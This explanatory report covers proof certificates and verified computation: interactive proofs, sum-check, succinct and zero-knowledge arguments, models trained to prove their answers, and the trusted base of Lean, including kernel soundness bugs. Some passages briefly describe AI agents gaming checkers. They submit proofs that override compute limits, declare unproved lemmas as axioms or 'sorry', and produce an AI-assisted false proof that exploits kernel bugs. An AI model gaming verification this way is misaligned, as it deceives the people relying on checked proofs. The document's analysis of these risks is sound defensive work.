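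**Trimming.** Solvers and AI models both try many steps that turn out to be unnecessary, and a program can remove them from the proof afterwards. In the four-clause example, the solver refuted the formula by adding "x" and then the empty clause. Suppose it had also learned the clause "y" along the way. A trimming program starts from the empty clause and works backwards, marking every clause used to derive one it has already marked. It never marks "y", so it deletes that clause. The program needs the whole proof before it can begin, so trimming is hard to combine with checking the proof while the solver is still running.

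The Fermat proof shows that trimming can leave a lot of waste. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents proved about 30,300 theorems and the final proof uses 29,500 of them, so trimming would remove less than 3% of the theorems. The duplicated lines are a bigger problem, but trimming does not remove them because the final theorem depends on every copy.

**Shared lemmas.** A proof that cites a named lemma can be far shorter than one that repeats the lemma's argument at each use. Suppose a theorem uses a lemma twice, that lemma uses another one twice, and so on for 30 levels. The prover writes 31 short proofs if the lemmas are named, but otherwise has to repeat the bottom lemma's proof 2³⁰ times, more than a billion. Real proofs rarely reach that extreme, but the duplicates in the Fermat project come to more than two million lines, roughly the size of Mathlib.

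Prove2Me reduces the work of compiling proofs by keeping statements and proofs in separate files. To check a proof, Lean loads only the statements that proof relies on, not their proofs, so many machines can check different theorems at the same time. However, checking theorems separately can miss circular reasoning, because if theorems A and B rely on each other, both can pass even though neither has been proved. Anthropic therefore checked that the dependency graph contains no loops, then built the whole proof as a single project. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the complete proof.

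In 2025, Alex Gu and colleagues trained a language model, ProofOptimizer, to simplify Lean proofs written by other models. They needed no human examples because Lean could check whether each shorter proof was still valid. Over repeated rounds, the model cut proof length by 87% on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, and by 57% on PutnamBench, which uses problems from a university competition. It cut one model's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 49%.

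The shorter proofs were also generally faster to check, but a short proof can still be slow, because one powerful command that replaces 50 explicit steps can take a minute to find them. For a consumer who checks finished proof terms, the length of the term matters more than the length of the source.

### What the prover spends

Searching for a proof uses compute on failed attempts as well as successful ones. In 2025, models often failed when they had to write verified code. On VERINA, a set of programming tasks in Lean by Zhe Ye and colleagues, the best general-purpose model wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks but a valid proof for only 3.6%, with one attempt at each. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for both a program and its proof. The success rates were 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny.

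Dafny's higher rate is partly due to its built-in verifier, which finds many of the proof steps itself, so the model has less to write.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proof writing suits language models because a checker rejects every invalid proof and forces the model to try again. The number of attempts needed depends on whether the failures are random. If each attempt had an independent 3.6% chance of success, a proof would take about 28 attempts on average. In practice, a model may solve an easy problem on its first try and fail on a hard one no matter how many times it tries.

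Models have improved a great deal since then. Logical Intelligence's prover Aleph has solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, a mathematics benchmark. For software, the best current evidence is complete projects, such as the 239 entry points that Claude verified and the xv6 kernel. Finished proofs don't show the success rate because they leave out failed attempts, but no model could have completed projects of this size in 2025.

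Proofs now take much less time to write. CertiRocq's human experts needed several months for their 4,200 lines, while Paraskevopoulou and Claude finished theirs in 94.5 hours. The xv6 project averaged about 16,000 lines of proof a day, more than seL4's developers averaged in a person-year. Experts still had to direct the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

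Anthropic reports that the Fermat proof used about six billion output tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. This is about 200,000 tokens per theorem, or 460 per line of the finished proof. A line of Lean is much shorter than 460 tokens, so most of the output must have been reasoning, reviews of statements and failed attempts.

### Which costs outgrow the output

For compiled programs, the length of a proof depends less on the length of the code than on the property being proved and the level of detail. xv6 has fewer lines of source code than seL4, yet its proof is eight times as long. Within a single proof method, proof length should grow roughly with the number of instructions, because most instructions need their own proof steps. Loops, shared memory and complicated calculations add more steps, so doubling the size of a program can more than double the length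 of its proof.

The length of a solver's certificate depends mainly on how long the solver searched. The triples problem produced about 1.5 megabytes of proof per second of processor time, and Schur number five about 4.5, though the formulas would fit in a small file. Going from two colours to five increased Schur's puzzle from 5 numbers to 161, and its proof from four short steps to 2 petabytes. Faster checkers reduce the time each step takes, but they do not change how quickly the proofs grow.

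The Fermat proof has between five and six times as many lines as Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to build, so each line takes more than three times as long on average. One reason is that Lean normally stops a command that uses too much computation, but about 11,700 of the proof's files override that limit, some raising it to 2,000 times the default and some removing it. The agents could submit slow proofs because the platform required only that they pass. A consumer who wants certificates that are quick to check therefore has to set a limit on checking time as well as a specification, and reject any certificate that exceeds the limit.

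## Checking a long proof without reading all of it

Checking a certificate step by step takes at least as long as reading it. If the consumer accepts a tiny, known chance of error, a checker can use random numbers and do far less work. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in 1977.

A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose a prover multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and sends the product, C. The schoolbook method takes about 10¹² multiplications. Freivalds' test takes far fewer:

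1. The checker fills a column r with 10,000 random zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r, and accepts if this gives the same column as step 2.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes 10⁸ multiplications, so one round takes about 3 × 10⁸.

If C is correct, the two columns always match. For an example where C is wrong, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends 51 instead of 50.

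| Random column r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

For any wrong product, at least half of the possible columns reveal the error, because changing one particular number in a column that misses the error produces a column that reveals it. A wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing all 20 rounds.

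A round of Freivalds' test takes about n² operations for n by n matrices. Every known method of multiplying such matrices takes more than that once n is large, including the methods that use fewer operations than the schoolbook one.

The prover must not know r before it sends C. If it knew that r would be (1, 1), it could add 1 to one number in a row of C and subtract 1 from the other, and the wrong product would pass the check.

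### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, unlike in Freivalds' check, the checker questions the prover. The two exchange messages over several rounds, and the checker chooses its questions at random. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can check but cannot ask questions about. Soundness is slightly weaker than for a certificate because a false claim can be accepted, but the chance of this is tiny however powerful the prover is.

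Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give the example of a prover who claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being right k times in a row.

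Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation. This theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, means that a checker with modest computing power can confirm that a formula is unsatisfiable or that a circuit never reaches a bad state, even though researchers doubt that such claims always have short certificates. However, the prover may need exponential time to answer the checker's questions.

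### One round of sum-check

The protocols behind this theorem turn logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The sum of a formula's values over all assignments is the number of assignments that satisfy it, so the sum is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable.

The sum-check protocol lets a checker confirm such a sum without calculating it. Take "x or y", which three of the four assignments satisfy, and suppose a dishonest prover claims that all four do. To keep the numbers small, both sides work with remainders after division by 101. The first round has three steps:

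1. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true answer is x + (x + 1 − x), or x + 1.
2. The prover's formula must be consistent with its claim, so its values at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to 4. The true formula gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100 as the value of x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 21, so the prover now has to defend the claim that the sum over y is 21 when x = 10. In fact it is 11.

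The number 10 doesn't correspond to true or false, but the arithmetic still works. The formulas x + 1 and 2x + 1 agree only at x = 0, so the prover had a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection. At any other value of x, it is left with another false claim that has one fewer variable.

In the second round only y remains, and the true formula is 10 + y − 10y. The prover needs a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 21, and sends 10 + y. The checker picks y = 7, for which the prover's formula gives 17. The checker then calculates x + y − xy itself for x = 10 and y = 7 and gets −53, which equals 48 modulo 101. This doesn't match 17, so the checker rejects the claim.

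A formula with 300 variables takes 300 rounds, although the sum has 2³⁰⁰ terms. Real systems use a much larger prime than 101. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and polynomials of degree at most 10, a false claim would have roughly a one in 10¹⁵ chance of surviving all 300 rounds.

As in Freivalds' test, the prover must send its answer before it learns the checker's random choice. If the prover had known that the checker would pick 10, it could have sent 86x + 60. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 206, which leaves remainder 4, and the value at 10 is 920, which leaves remainder 11, the true sum. The prover would then have needed to prove only a true claim.

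Questions in PSPACE can also alternate between "for every" and "there is", as in "for every move there is a reply". Translating these into arithmetic can make the degree of the polynomials grow exponentially. To keep the degree low, the prover replaces higher powers of a variable with the variable itself after each operation, so x³y becomes xy. Both have the same value for every truth assignment because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. An extra round lets the checker confirm the change.

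### Interactive proofs in practice

The provers in the original theorem go through every assignment, which takes too long for real problems. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) shows how to avoid this for solvers that use binary decision diagrams. The intermediate results of such a solver already contain the polynomials the prover needs, so the prover only has to evaluate them at the points the checker chooses. As a result, running the prover takes about 2.8 times as long as solving alone.

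Their tool, blic, solves formulas with "for every" and "there is". In one experiment, they compared it with PGBDDQ, a solver that writes ordinary certificates, on formulas that describe a domino-placing game. The table shows results for unsatisfiable formulas:

| Game size | PGBDDQ certificate (MiB) | Data exchanged by blic (MiB) | Checking PGBDDQ's certificate (s) | Checking with blic (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
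| 10 | 8.45 | 1.20 | 3.83 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 199 | 11.6 | 79 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 7,468 | 133 | 5,464 | 0.99 |

PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, a slow language, which explains part of the difference but not why the gap in checking time grows from a factor of about 400 to more than 5,000. On a broader set of 172 problems, blic solved 96 within ten minutes, and the best conventional solver solved 98.

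Czerner and his co-authors applied the method to model checking, which determines how a system can behave over time, such as whether it can always return to a safe state. Their tool, iSMC, finished 53 problems from a 2025 competition within 15 minutes each. Proving took about twice as long as solving, checking never took more than 3.6 seconds, and the chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million. The solver itself was almost six times slower than NuSMV, an established tool that produces no certificates.

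To save memory, iSMC can send its questions in reverse order, but the prover then receives the random numbers too early. This is sound only if the prover discards each question before it answers the next. Czerner and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a program that may have bugs but is not malicious, especially if its code is public. A consumer who distrusts the prover would have to use the original order, which uses more memory.

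Both tools certify only computations that use binary decision diagrams, while the best SAT solvers use clause learning. Czerner, Esparza and Valentin Krasotin have also designed an interactive proof for an older method based on resolution, but not for clause learning.

### Proofs designed for spot checks

Interaction is inconvenient when many consumers want to check the same proof, because the prover has to answer each of them. A probabilistically checkable proof is a written proof formatted so that a checker that reads a few randomly chosen places will probably detect whether the proof is invalid.

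Ordinary proofs can't be checked reliably without reading every step. If a proof has a billion steps and one is false, a checker that reads 100 at random has a one in ten million chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues had a similar problem with their proofs of inference. Checking one random unit of a neural network often failed to distinguish between models, because the differences usually appeared only in the later layers. Their method therefore checks whole paths through the network.

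A better format spreads every error over almost the entire proof. Suppose a proof consists of two numbers, 3 and 5. The prover finds the line 2x + 1, which has these values at x = 1 and x = 2, and writes down its value for every x from 0 to 100, again using remainders after division by 101. If the second number were 6 instead of 5, the line would be 3x, which agrees with 2x + 1 only at x = 1. Changing one of the two numbers therefore changes 100 of the 101 entries in the table, so a checker who reads one entry at random is very likely to see a changed one. Longer proofs need polynomials of higher degree or with more variables. The checker also has to test that the table really comes from such a polynomial, since a dishonest prover could write down anything.

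In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy used this idea to convert any formal proof into one that a checker can test in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. For the 2-petabyte certificate for Schur number five, the base-2 logarithm of the number of bits is about 54, and doubling the certificate would raise it by only 1. The conversion takes time only slightly more than proportional to the proof's length. The theorem must also be encoded, because a checker that reads only a few places would miss a small change in its statement.

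"Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time" (1991) suggested that one reliable personal computer could monitor many supercomputers running powerful but unreliable software. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that the checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The early constructions required far too much computation to be practical, but they led to methods that are now in use.

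### From a logical statement to a polynomial

To apply these methods to a formal proof, the prover first has to express "every step follows the rules" as a statement about polynomials. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives a short translation. Unlike in sum-check, true is 0 and false is any positive number:

| Logical statement | Polynomial |
|---|---|
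| s = t | (s − t)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |
| P holds for every column of a table | The sum of P over the columns |

Squaring makes the term for every unequal pair positive. A sum of nonnegative numbers is 0 only if every number is 0, and a product is 0 if at least one factor is 0.

Gabbay's main example is a certificate that 2² = 4, using the rules a⁰ = 1 and aᵇ⁺¹ = a × aᵇ. The certificate is a table in which each column records one step:

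| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Column of the previous step | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each column must satisfy either the first rule or the second. The first rule requires an exponent of 0 and a result of 1, but column 3 has 2 and 4, so its first polynomial is (2 − 0)² + (4 − 1)² = 13. Column 3 satisfies the second rule because its base is the same as in column 2, its exponent is one higher, and its result is 2 × 2. Its second polynomial is therefore 0, and the product of the two is 13 × 0 = 0. If the prover had written 5 as the result, the polynomials would be 20 and 1, and their nonzero product, 20, would show that the column is wrong.

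The last row contains the evidence. A table with only column 3 would state a true fact, but it would fail because the column refers to a step that is missing. (Column 1 uses the first rule and has no previous step, so its entry can be any column number.)

This translation needs care in the many cryptographic systems that calculate with remainders after division by a prime. If two equations are wrong by 1 and by 10, the squares add up to 1 + 100 = 101, which counts as 0 when the prime is 101, as if both equations were correct. Gabbay suggests using proof systems that can handle whole numbers directly, or encoding the same conditions differently. He proposes attaching such proofs to the actions of AI agents, but has not yet measured how much work it takes to produce them.

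### Succinct arguments

A succinct argument combines these ideas in one short file that anyone can check without further contact with the prover. In a typical design, the prover does the following:

1. It runs an ordinary checker on the full certificate and records every step of the run.
2. It translates the record into polynomials and writes a table of their values.
3. It commits to the table, so that it can't alter the values later.
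4. It answers random questions about the table, revealing only the values needed.

The prover makes the commitment with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Nobody should be able to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. The prover calculates a fingerprint for each pair of values, then for each pair of those fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which it publishes. To reveal one value out of a billion, it supplies about 30 fingerprints that link the value to the published fingerprint.

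The prover can also calculate the questions itself from the fingerprint of everything it has committed to so far. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes this method, known as the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, and notes that its security depends on computational hardness. The prover cannot easily predict the questions before it has committed to its answers. The method works only if the checker's random choices can be public, so it would not work for the two networks, where the checker has to hide which one it picked.

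A live checker can refuse to continue after one wrong answer, so an error probability of one in four million is adequate for iSMC's live checker. Without the interaction, a prover can change its table and try again until it gets questions it can answer. It might succeed after about four million attempts, so succinct arguments need a much smaller error probability.

Succinct arguments also take far more work to produce, typically 1,000 times the original computation or more according to Anchuri and colleagues, because the prover performs cryptographic operations for every elementary step. For a formal proof, this factor applies to checking the proof, not finding it. Lean's kernel needs about 13 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, so at a factor of 1,000 a succinct argument for that check would take about nine days, or a little over two hours on 96 cores. Checking the certificate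 for Schur number five took 36 years of processor time, so an argument for that check would take 36,000 years at the same factor.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time, since a straightforward prover keeps the whole table while it answers questions.

### Formal proofs in zero knowledge

Most work on combining cryptography with formal proofs has aimed at secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a claim is true but reveals nothing else. A company might want to show that its program is safe without publishing the formal proof, whose steps can reveal how the program or the company's tools work.

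*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) did this for resolution proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable. Its system, ZKUNSAT, gives each literal a number and turns each clause into a polynomial that is 0 at the numbers of its literals. If x, y and z have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, "x or y" becomes (X − 1)(X − 2), and "x or y or z" becomes (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3). The first polynomial divides the second, which shows that the first clause implies the second. The prover supplies the quotient, X − 3, in hidden form, and a cryptographic protocol checks the multiplication at a random value of X. The system reveals only the number of steps and the length of the longest clause.

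ZKUNSAT verified proofs about Linux and Windows device drivers in under five minutes each. Luo and colleagues then tried larger proofs about programs that use decimal arithmetic, including these four:

| Program | Steps in the proof | Longest clause (literals) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| rlim-invariant | 481,000 | 198 | 32 minutes |
| interpolation | 135,000 | 790 | 63 minutes |
| zonotope-tight | 64,000 | 2,887 | 3 hours 6 minutes |
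| interpolation2 | 600,000 | 1,047 | Ran out of memory |

By comparison, the verified ACL2 checker took seconds to check an ordinary certificate with about as many steps as zonotope-tight's, though the two proofs are of different kinds. Luo and colleagues estimate that their test cases cover the range of sizes needed for 98.7% of a sample of 814 tasks from a software verification competition, but the tool considered only two passes through each loop in those tasks.

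ZKUNSAT hides the proof but does not make it quick to check. Couillard and colleagues point out that the checker's work still grows with the length of the proof, which can be exponentially longer than the formula. A newer design based on succinct arguments made checking about 11 times faster on ten formulas, and reduced the data the checker receives by a factor of about 410.

The formula that ZKUNSAT refutes is normally public. This is a problem for a chip designer who wants to prove that a secret circuit computes the same function as a public one, because the formula describes both circuits and would reveal the secret one. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) extends the method to secret formulas. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends the method from SAT to SMT.

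Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, which produces a succinct zero-knowledge argument that the prover has a valid Lean proof of a public theorem. The underlying computation is type checking, as in the original proof-carrying code. According to *microlean macrolean* (2026), a student project at MIT, zkPi omits Lean's quotient types, which let a proof treat different expressions such as 1/2 and 2/4 as the same object. It also omits a rule that identifies a function f with "the function that takes x to f(x)". The students tried to avoid zkPi's hand-designed circuits by writing a small type checker in Lurk, a programming language made for succinct arguments.

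### Models trained to prove their answers

A checker can also help train the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model self-proving if it usually proves to a fixed checker that its answers are right. The success rate is an average over the questions the model is likely to receive. The checker's soundness is a much stronger guarantee because it covers every question and every prover, including one built with full knowledge of the checker.

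Researchers trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of this equation, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

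| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the second row gave the correct answer nearly every time but could prove only about three-fifths of its answers, so a consumer who insisted on a proof would have rejected many correct ones. Adding intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor by repeated division, closed most of the gap. The models could also prove answers that took more steps of the algorithm than the training examples had shown.

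The task was simple, and each model learned only that task. The checker sent no queries, so the proof was an ordinary certificate, and the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to take part in an interactive proof.

Rewarding a model when a checker accepts its output has since become a standard way to train language models, usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Amit and colleagues describe it as an implementation of their method. But in much of this training, the checker compares the model's answer with a known correct one. A consumer with a new question has no such answer, so the training may make the model more accurate without giving the consumer anything to check.

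Other researchers use a language model as the checker. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the checker learns along with the prover. This extends the idea to tasks for which nobody can write a checker by hand, but soundness is no longer guaranteed by a theorem. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model near the limit of its competence may reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones, and therefore measures how well the arrangement separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) raises a similar problem with human checkers, because earlier guarantees assumed an idealised person whose judgements in different rounds were independent.

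### When the trade is worth making

A succinct argument usually isn't worth producing for a single consumer who can run the ordinary checker, because producing it takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the check it replaces. It becomes worthwhile when more than about 1,000 consumers want to check the same certificate, or when they have only phones or other small devices. The Fermat proof is a natural candidate because few people own a machine that can build it.

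Interactive proofs can require much less computation from the prover, as blic and iSMC show, but only where someone has found a protocol that fits the solver. Anchuri and colleagues describe another option that requires little computation, for consumers who can hire two provers and trust that at least one is honest. If the provers disagree about the result of a long computation, the consumer asks each for the state of the computation halfway through. If the two states differ, the first disagreement lies in the first half, and otherwise it lies in the second. Repeating this about 40 times narrows a trillion steps down to one, which the consumer can check directly. If both provers are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, this method won't detect the error.

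Repeating the test or using a larger prime can make the chance of error smaller than the chance of a hardware fault, so this error is rarely a serious objection. But that calculation assumes that the protocol is sound. The Lean library *ArkLib* contains machine-checked soundness proofs for sum-check and for newer components of succinct arguments.

Cryptographic assumptions are harder to assess. Freivalds' test and sum-check need none, only random numbers that the prover cannot predict, so no advance in codebreaking can weaken them. Succinct arguments depend on problems that the prover must be unable to solve, and these differ from one design to another:

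- **Hash functions.** The prover could cheat if it could find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.
- **Elliptic curves.** Many of the shortest arguments rely on these, and a large enough quantum computer could forge them. According to *microlean macrolean*, Google recently announced a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, and used a zero-knowledge proof to do so without publishing the method.
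- **Lattices.** Some newer designs use problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, which should resist quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by a Claude model, on certain structured lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that it does not break the US encryption and signature standards but expects the attack to improve.

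The lattice attack gives no reason to doubt arguments that use only hash functions. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also told the US government about unpublished cryptographic weaknesses, so outsiders can't yet tell which designs, if any, those affect. If an assumption fails, new arguments that rely on it prove nothing, though arguments that consumers accepted earlier don't become false. A prover who has kept the full certificate can publish it for consumers to check directly, but this gives up any secrecy the argument was meant to protect.

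## What a checked proof still leaves to trust

Whether a consumer checks an ordinary certificate or a succinct argument, the result is only as reliable as the trusted base. For a verified program, the trusted base has five main parts:

- the specification;
- the translation, which turns the program and its specification into the logical statement that the certificate proves;
- the parsers, which read the program, the statement and the certificate from files;
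- the checker, with the axioms and rules of logic it applies;
- the compiler, hardware and runtime. (A runtime is code that a programming language adds to every program, for example to manage memory.)

A mathematical theorem needs no translation from code, but the other parts still apply. In 2026, researchers, many of them using AI models, found mistakes in each of the first four parts and in Lean's runtime.

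### A false proof that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually leads to 1 from every starting number. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust.

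De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a programming mistake in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. These are data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree that consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel did not check one part of some of these definitions. A prover could use this gap to make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

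Lean's front end, which processes what users type, does check that part, so the bug did not affect ordinary work. A proof could trigger the bug only if it included code that sent a definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such code, but de Moura disagreed. He argued that the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, because an attacker can also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

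On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Their release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warns that the bug also affected comparator, which replays finished proofs in the same kernel. Six days earlier the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol's help. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says comparator was safe from that bug because exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel.

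Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the old version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was gone from newer versions. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

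### Mistakes underneath the kernel

Ten AI agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, and proved it correct. One of their main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. (By itself, this theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing.)

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this library, lean-zip, in April 2026. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which tested the code more than 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but two problems elsewhere:

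- **A memory error in Lean's runtime.** When the runtime calculated how much memory to reserve, the number could wrap around, like the 64-bit counter in the earlier example. The runtime would then reserve far too little, and data could overwrite neighbouring memory. Every version of Lean at the time had this flaw.
- **A crash in the code that reads archive files.** This code did not check whether a size stated in the file was plausible, and the agents had proved nothing about it.

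More proofs could have prevented the crash. The memory error is harder to rule out, because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works correctly.

Much of Lean is written in Lean, so such errors can also affect the proof assistant itself. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean's editor displaying the marks of a correct proof next to nonsense. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The company came across it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

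### A second checker

The most direct remedy is to check every proof with two kernels written by different people. A false proof then passes only if it exploits a bug in each kernel, as the Collatz proof did.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is sceptical of this remedy in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on Machine Logic. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and related systems start from a few axioms and derive inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, so a mistake in the code that derives them cannot produce a contradiction. This takes far more work than building such features into the kernel, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

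Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave the kind of cases Paulson had asked for. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes and found several, all of which nanoda caught. Because these came from a deliberate search, they show that a second checker can catch kernel errors, but not how often it would in practice.

The second checker must also differ enough from the first. *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro's checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its handling of inductive types follows the official code. Carneiro is also proving his checker correct, which has already exposed one soundness bug. The proof did not yet cover inductive types in July, and de Moura expects that finishing it would have revealed the Collatz bug.

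Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction. De Moura notes that con-leche could still give wrong answers if the compiler or runtime had a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean and Rust have different compilers and runtimes, so a single bug is unlikely to affect both kernels.

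A consistency proof has to assume something, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Lean bugs described above were all coding mistakes and did not involve the assumption that set theory is consistent.

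Running extra kernels takes time and memory. According to de Moura, the current method cannot handle the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### Listing the axioms

A kernel confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, but a prover can add axioms. An AI model that failed to prove a lemma could declare it an axiom, or use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Some Lean commands also settle a step by running compiled code and recording the result as an axiom, so the consumer must trust Lean's compiler.

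Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and most proofs need at most three standard ones. The list helps catch careless mistakes but is less useful against deception. In a forum discussion, Rute (2025) pointed out that the command that prints the list is user-interface code and may have bugs.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. A proof is honest if its author is trying to make it valid, even if it contains mistakes. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, and it recommends checking malicious proofs with comparator. After the summer's bugs, Lean's release notes add that some kernel mistakes can make comparator accept an invalid proof unless the consumer also runs a checker such as nanoda.

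### Checkers that no person has read

Proofs about programs often rely on an SMT solver and on the translation of code into formulas. Philipp's project tried to remove both from the trusted base, and it certified all 3,726 of Verus's queries to Z3.

In this project, a person decides what to build and reviews the specifications. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code and proofs, which nobody reads. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote one checker that comes from Isabelle, with a proof of soundness, and a faster one in Rust that they verified with Verus. Each piece of software also has a manifest that lists what the consumer still has to trust.

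Using Verus to verify the Rust checkers looks circular, because Verus relies on Z3, the solver they are supposed to check. Philipp therefore had the checkers certify every answer that Z3 gave during that verification, and required the Isabelle checker, which needs neither Verus nor Z3, to accept the certificates too. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 certificates, and a separate Isabelle-based checker for bit-level arithmetic handled the other 16. The process took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 for Verus's original run.

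Most of the 3,726 queries came from the three Rust checkers themselves, and only 193 came from 17 small example programs. Philipp acknowledges that the perfect score shows the format covers the code it was built for. The score does not predict how well the method would work on other people's programs.

The agents also built two checkers for answer-set programming, a rule-based language that researchers have used to search for attacks on security protocols. Both checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs of the solver, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

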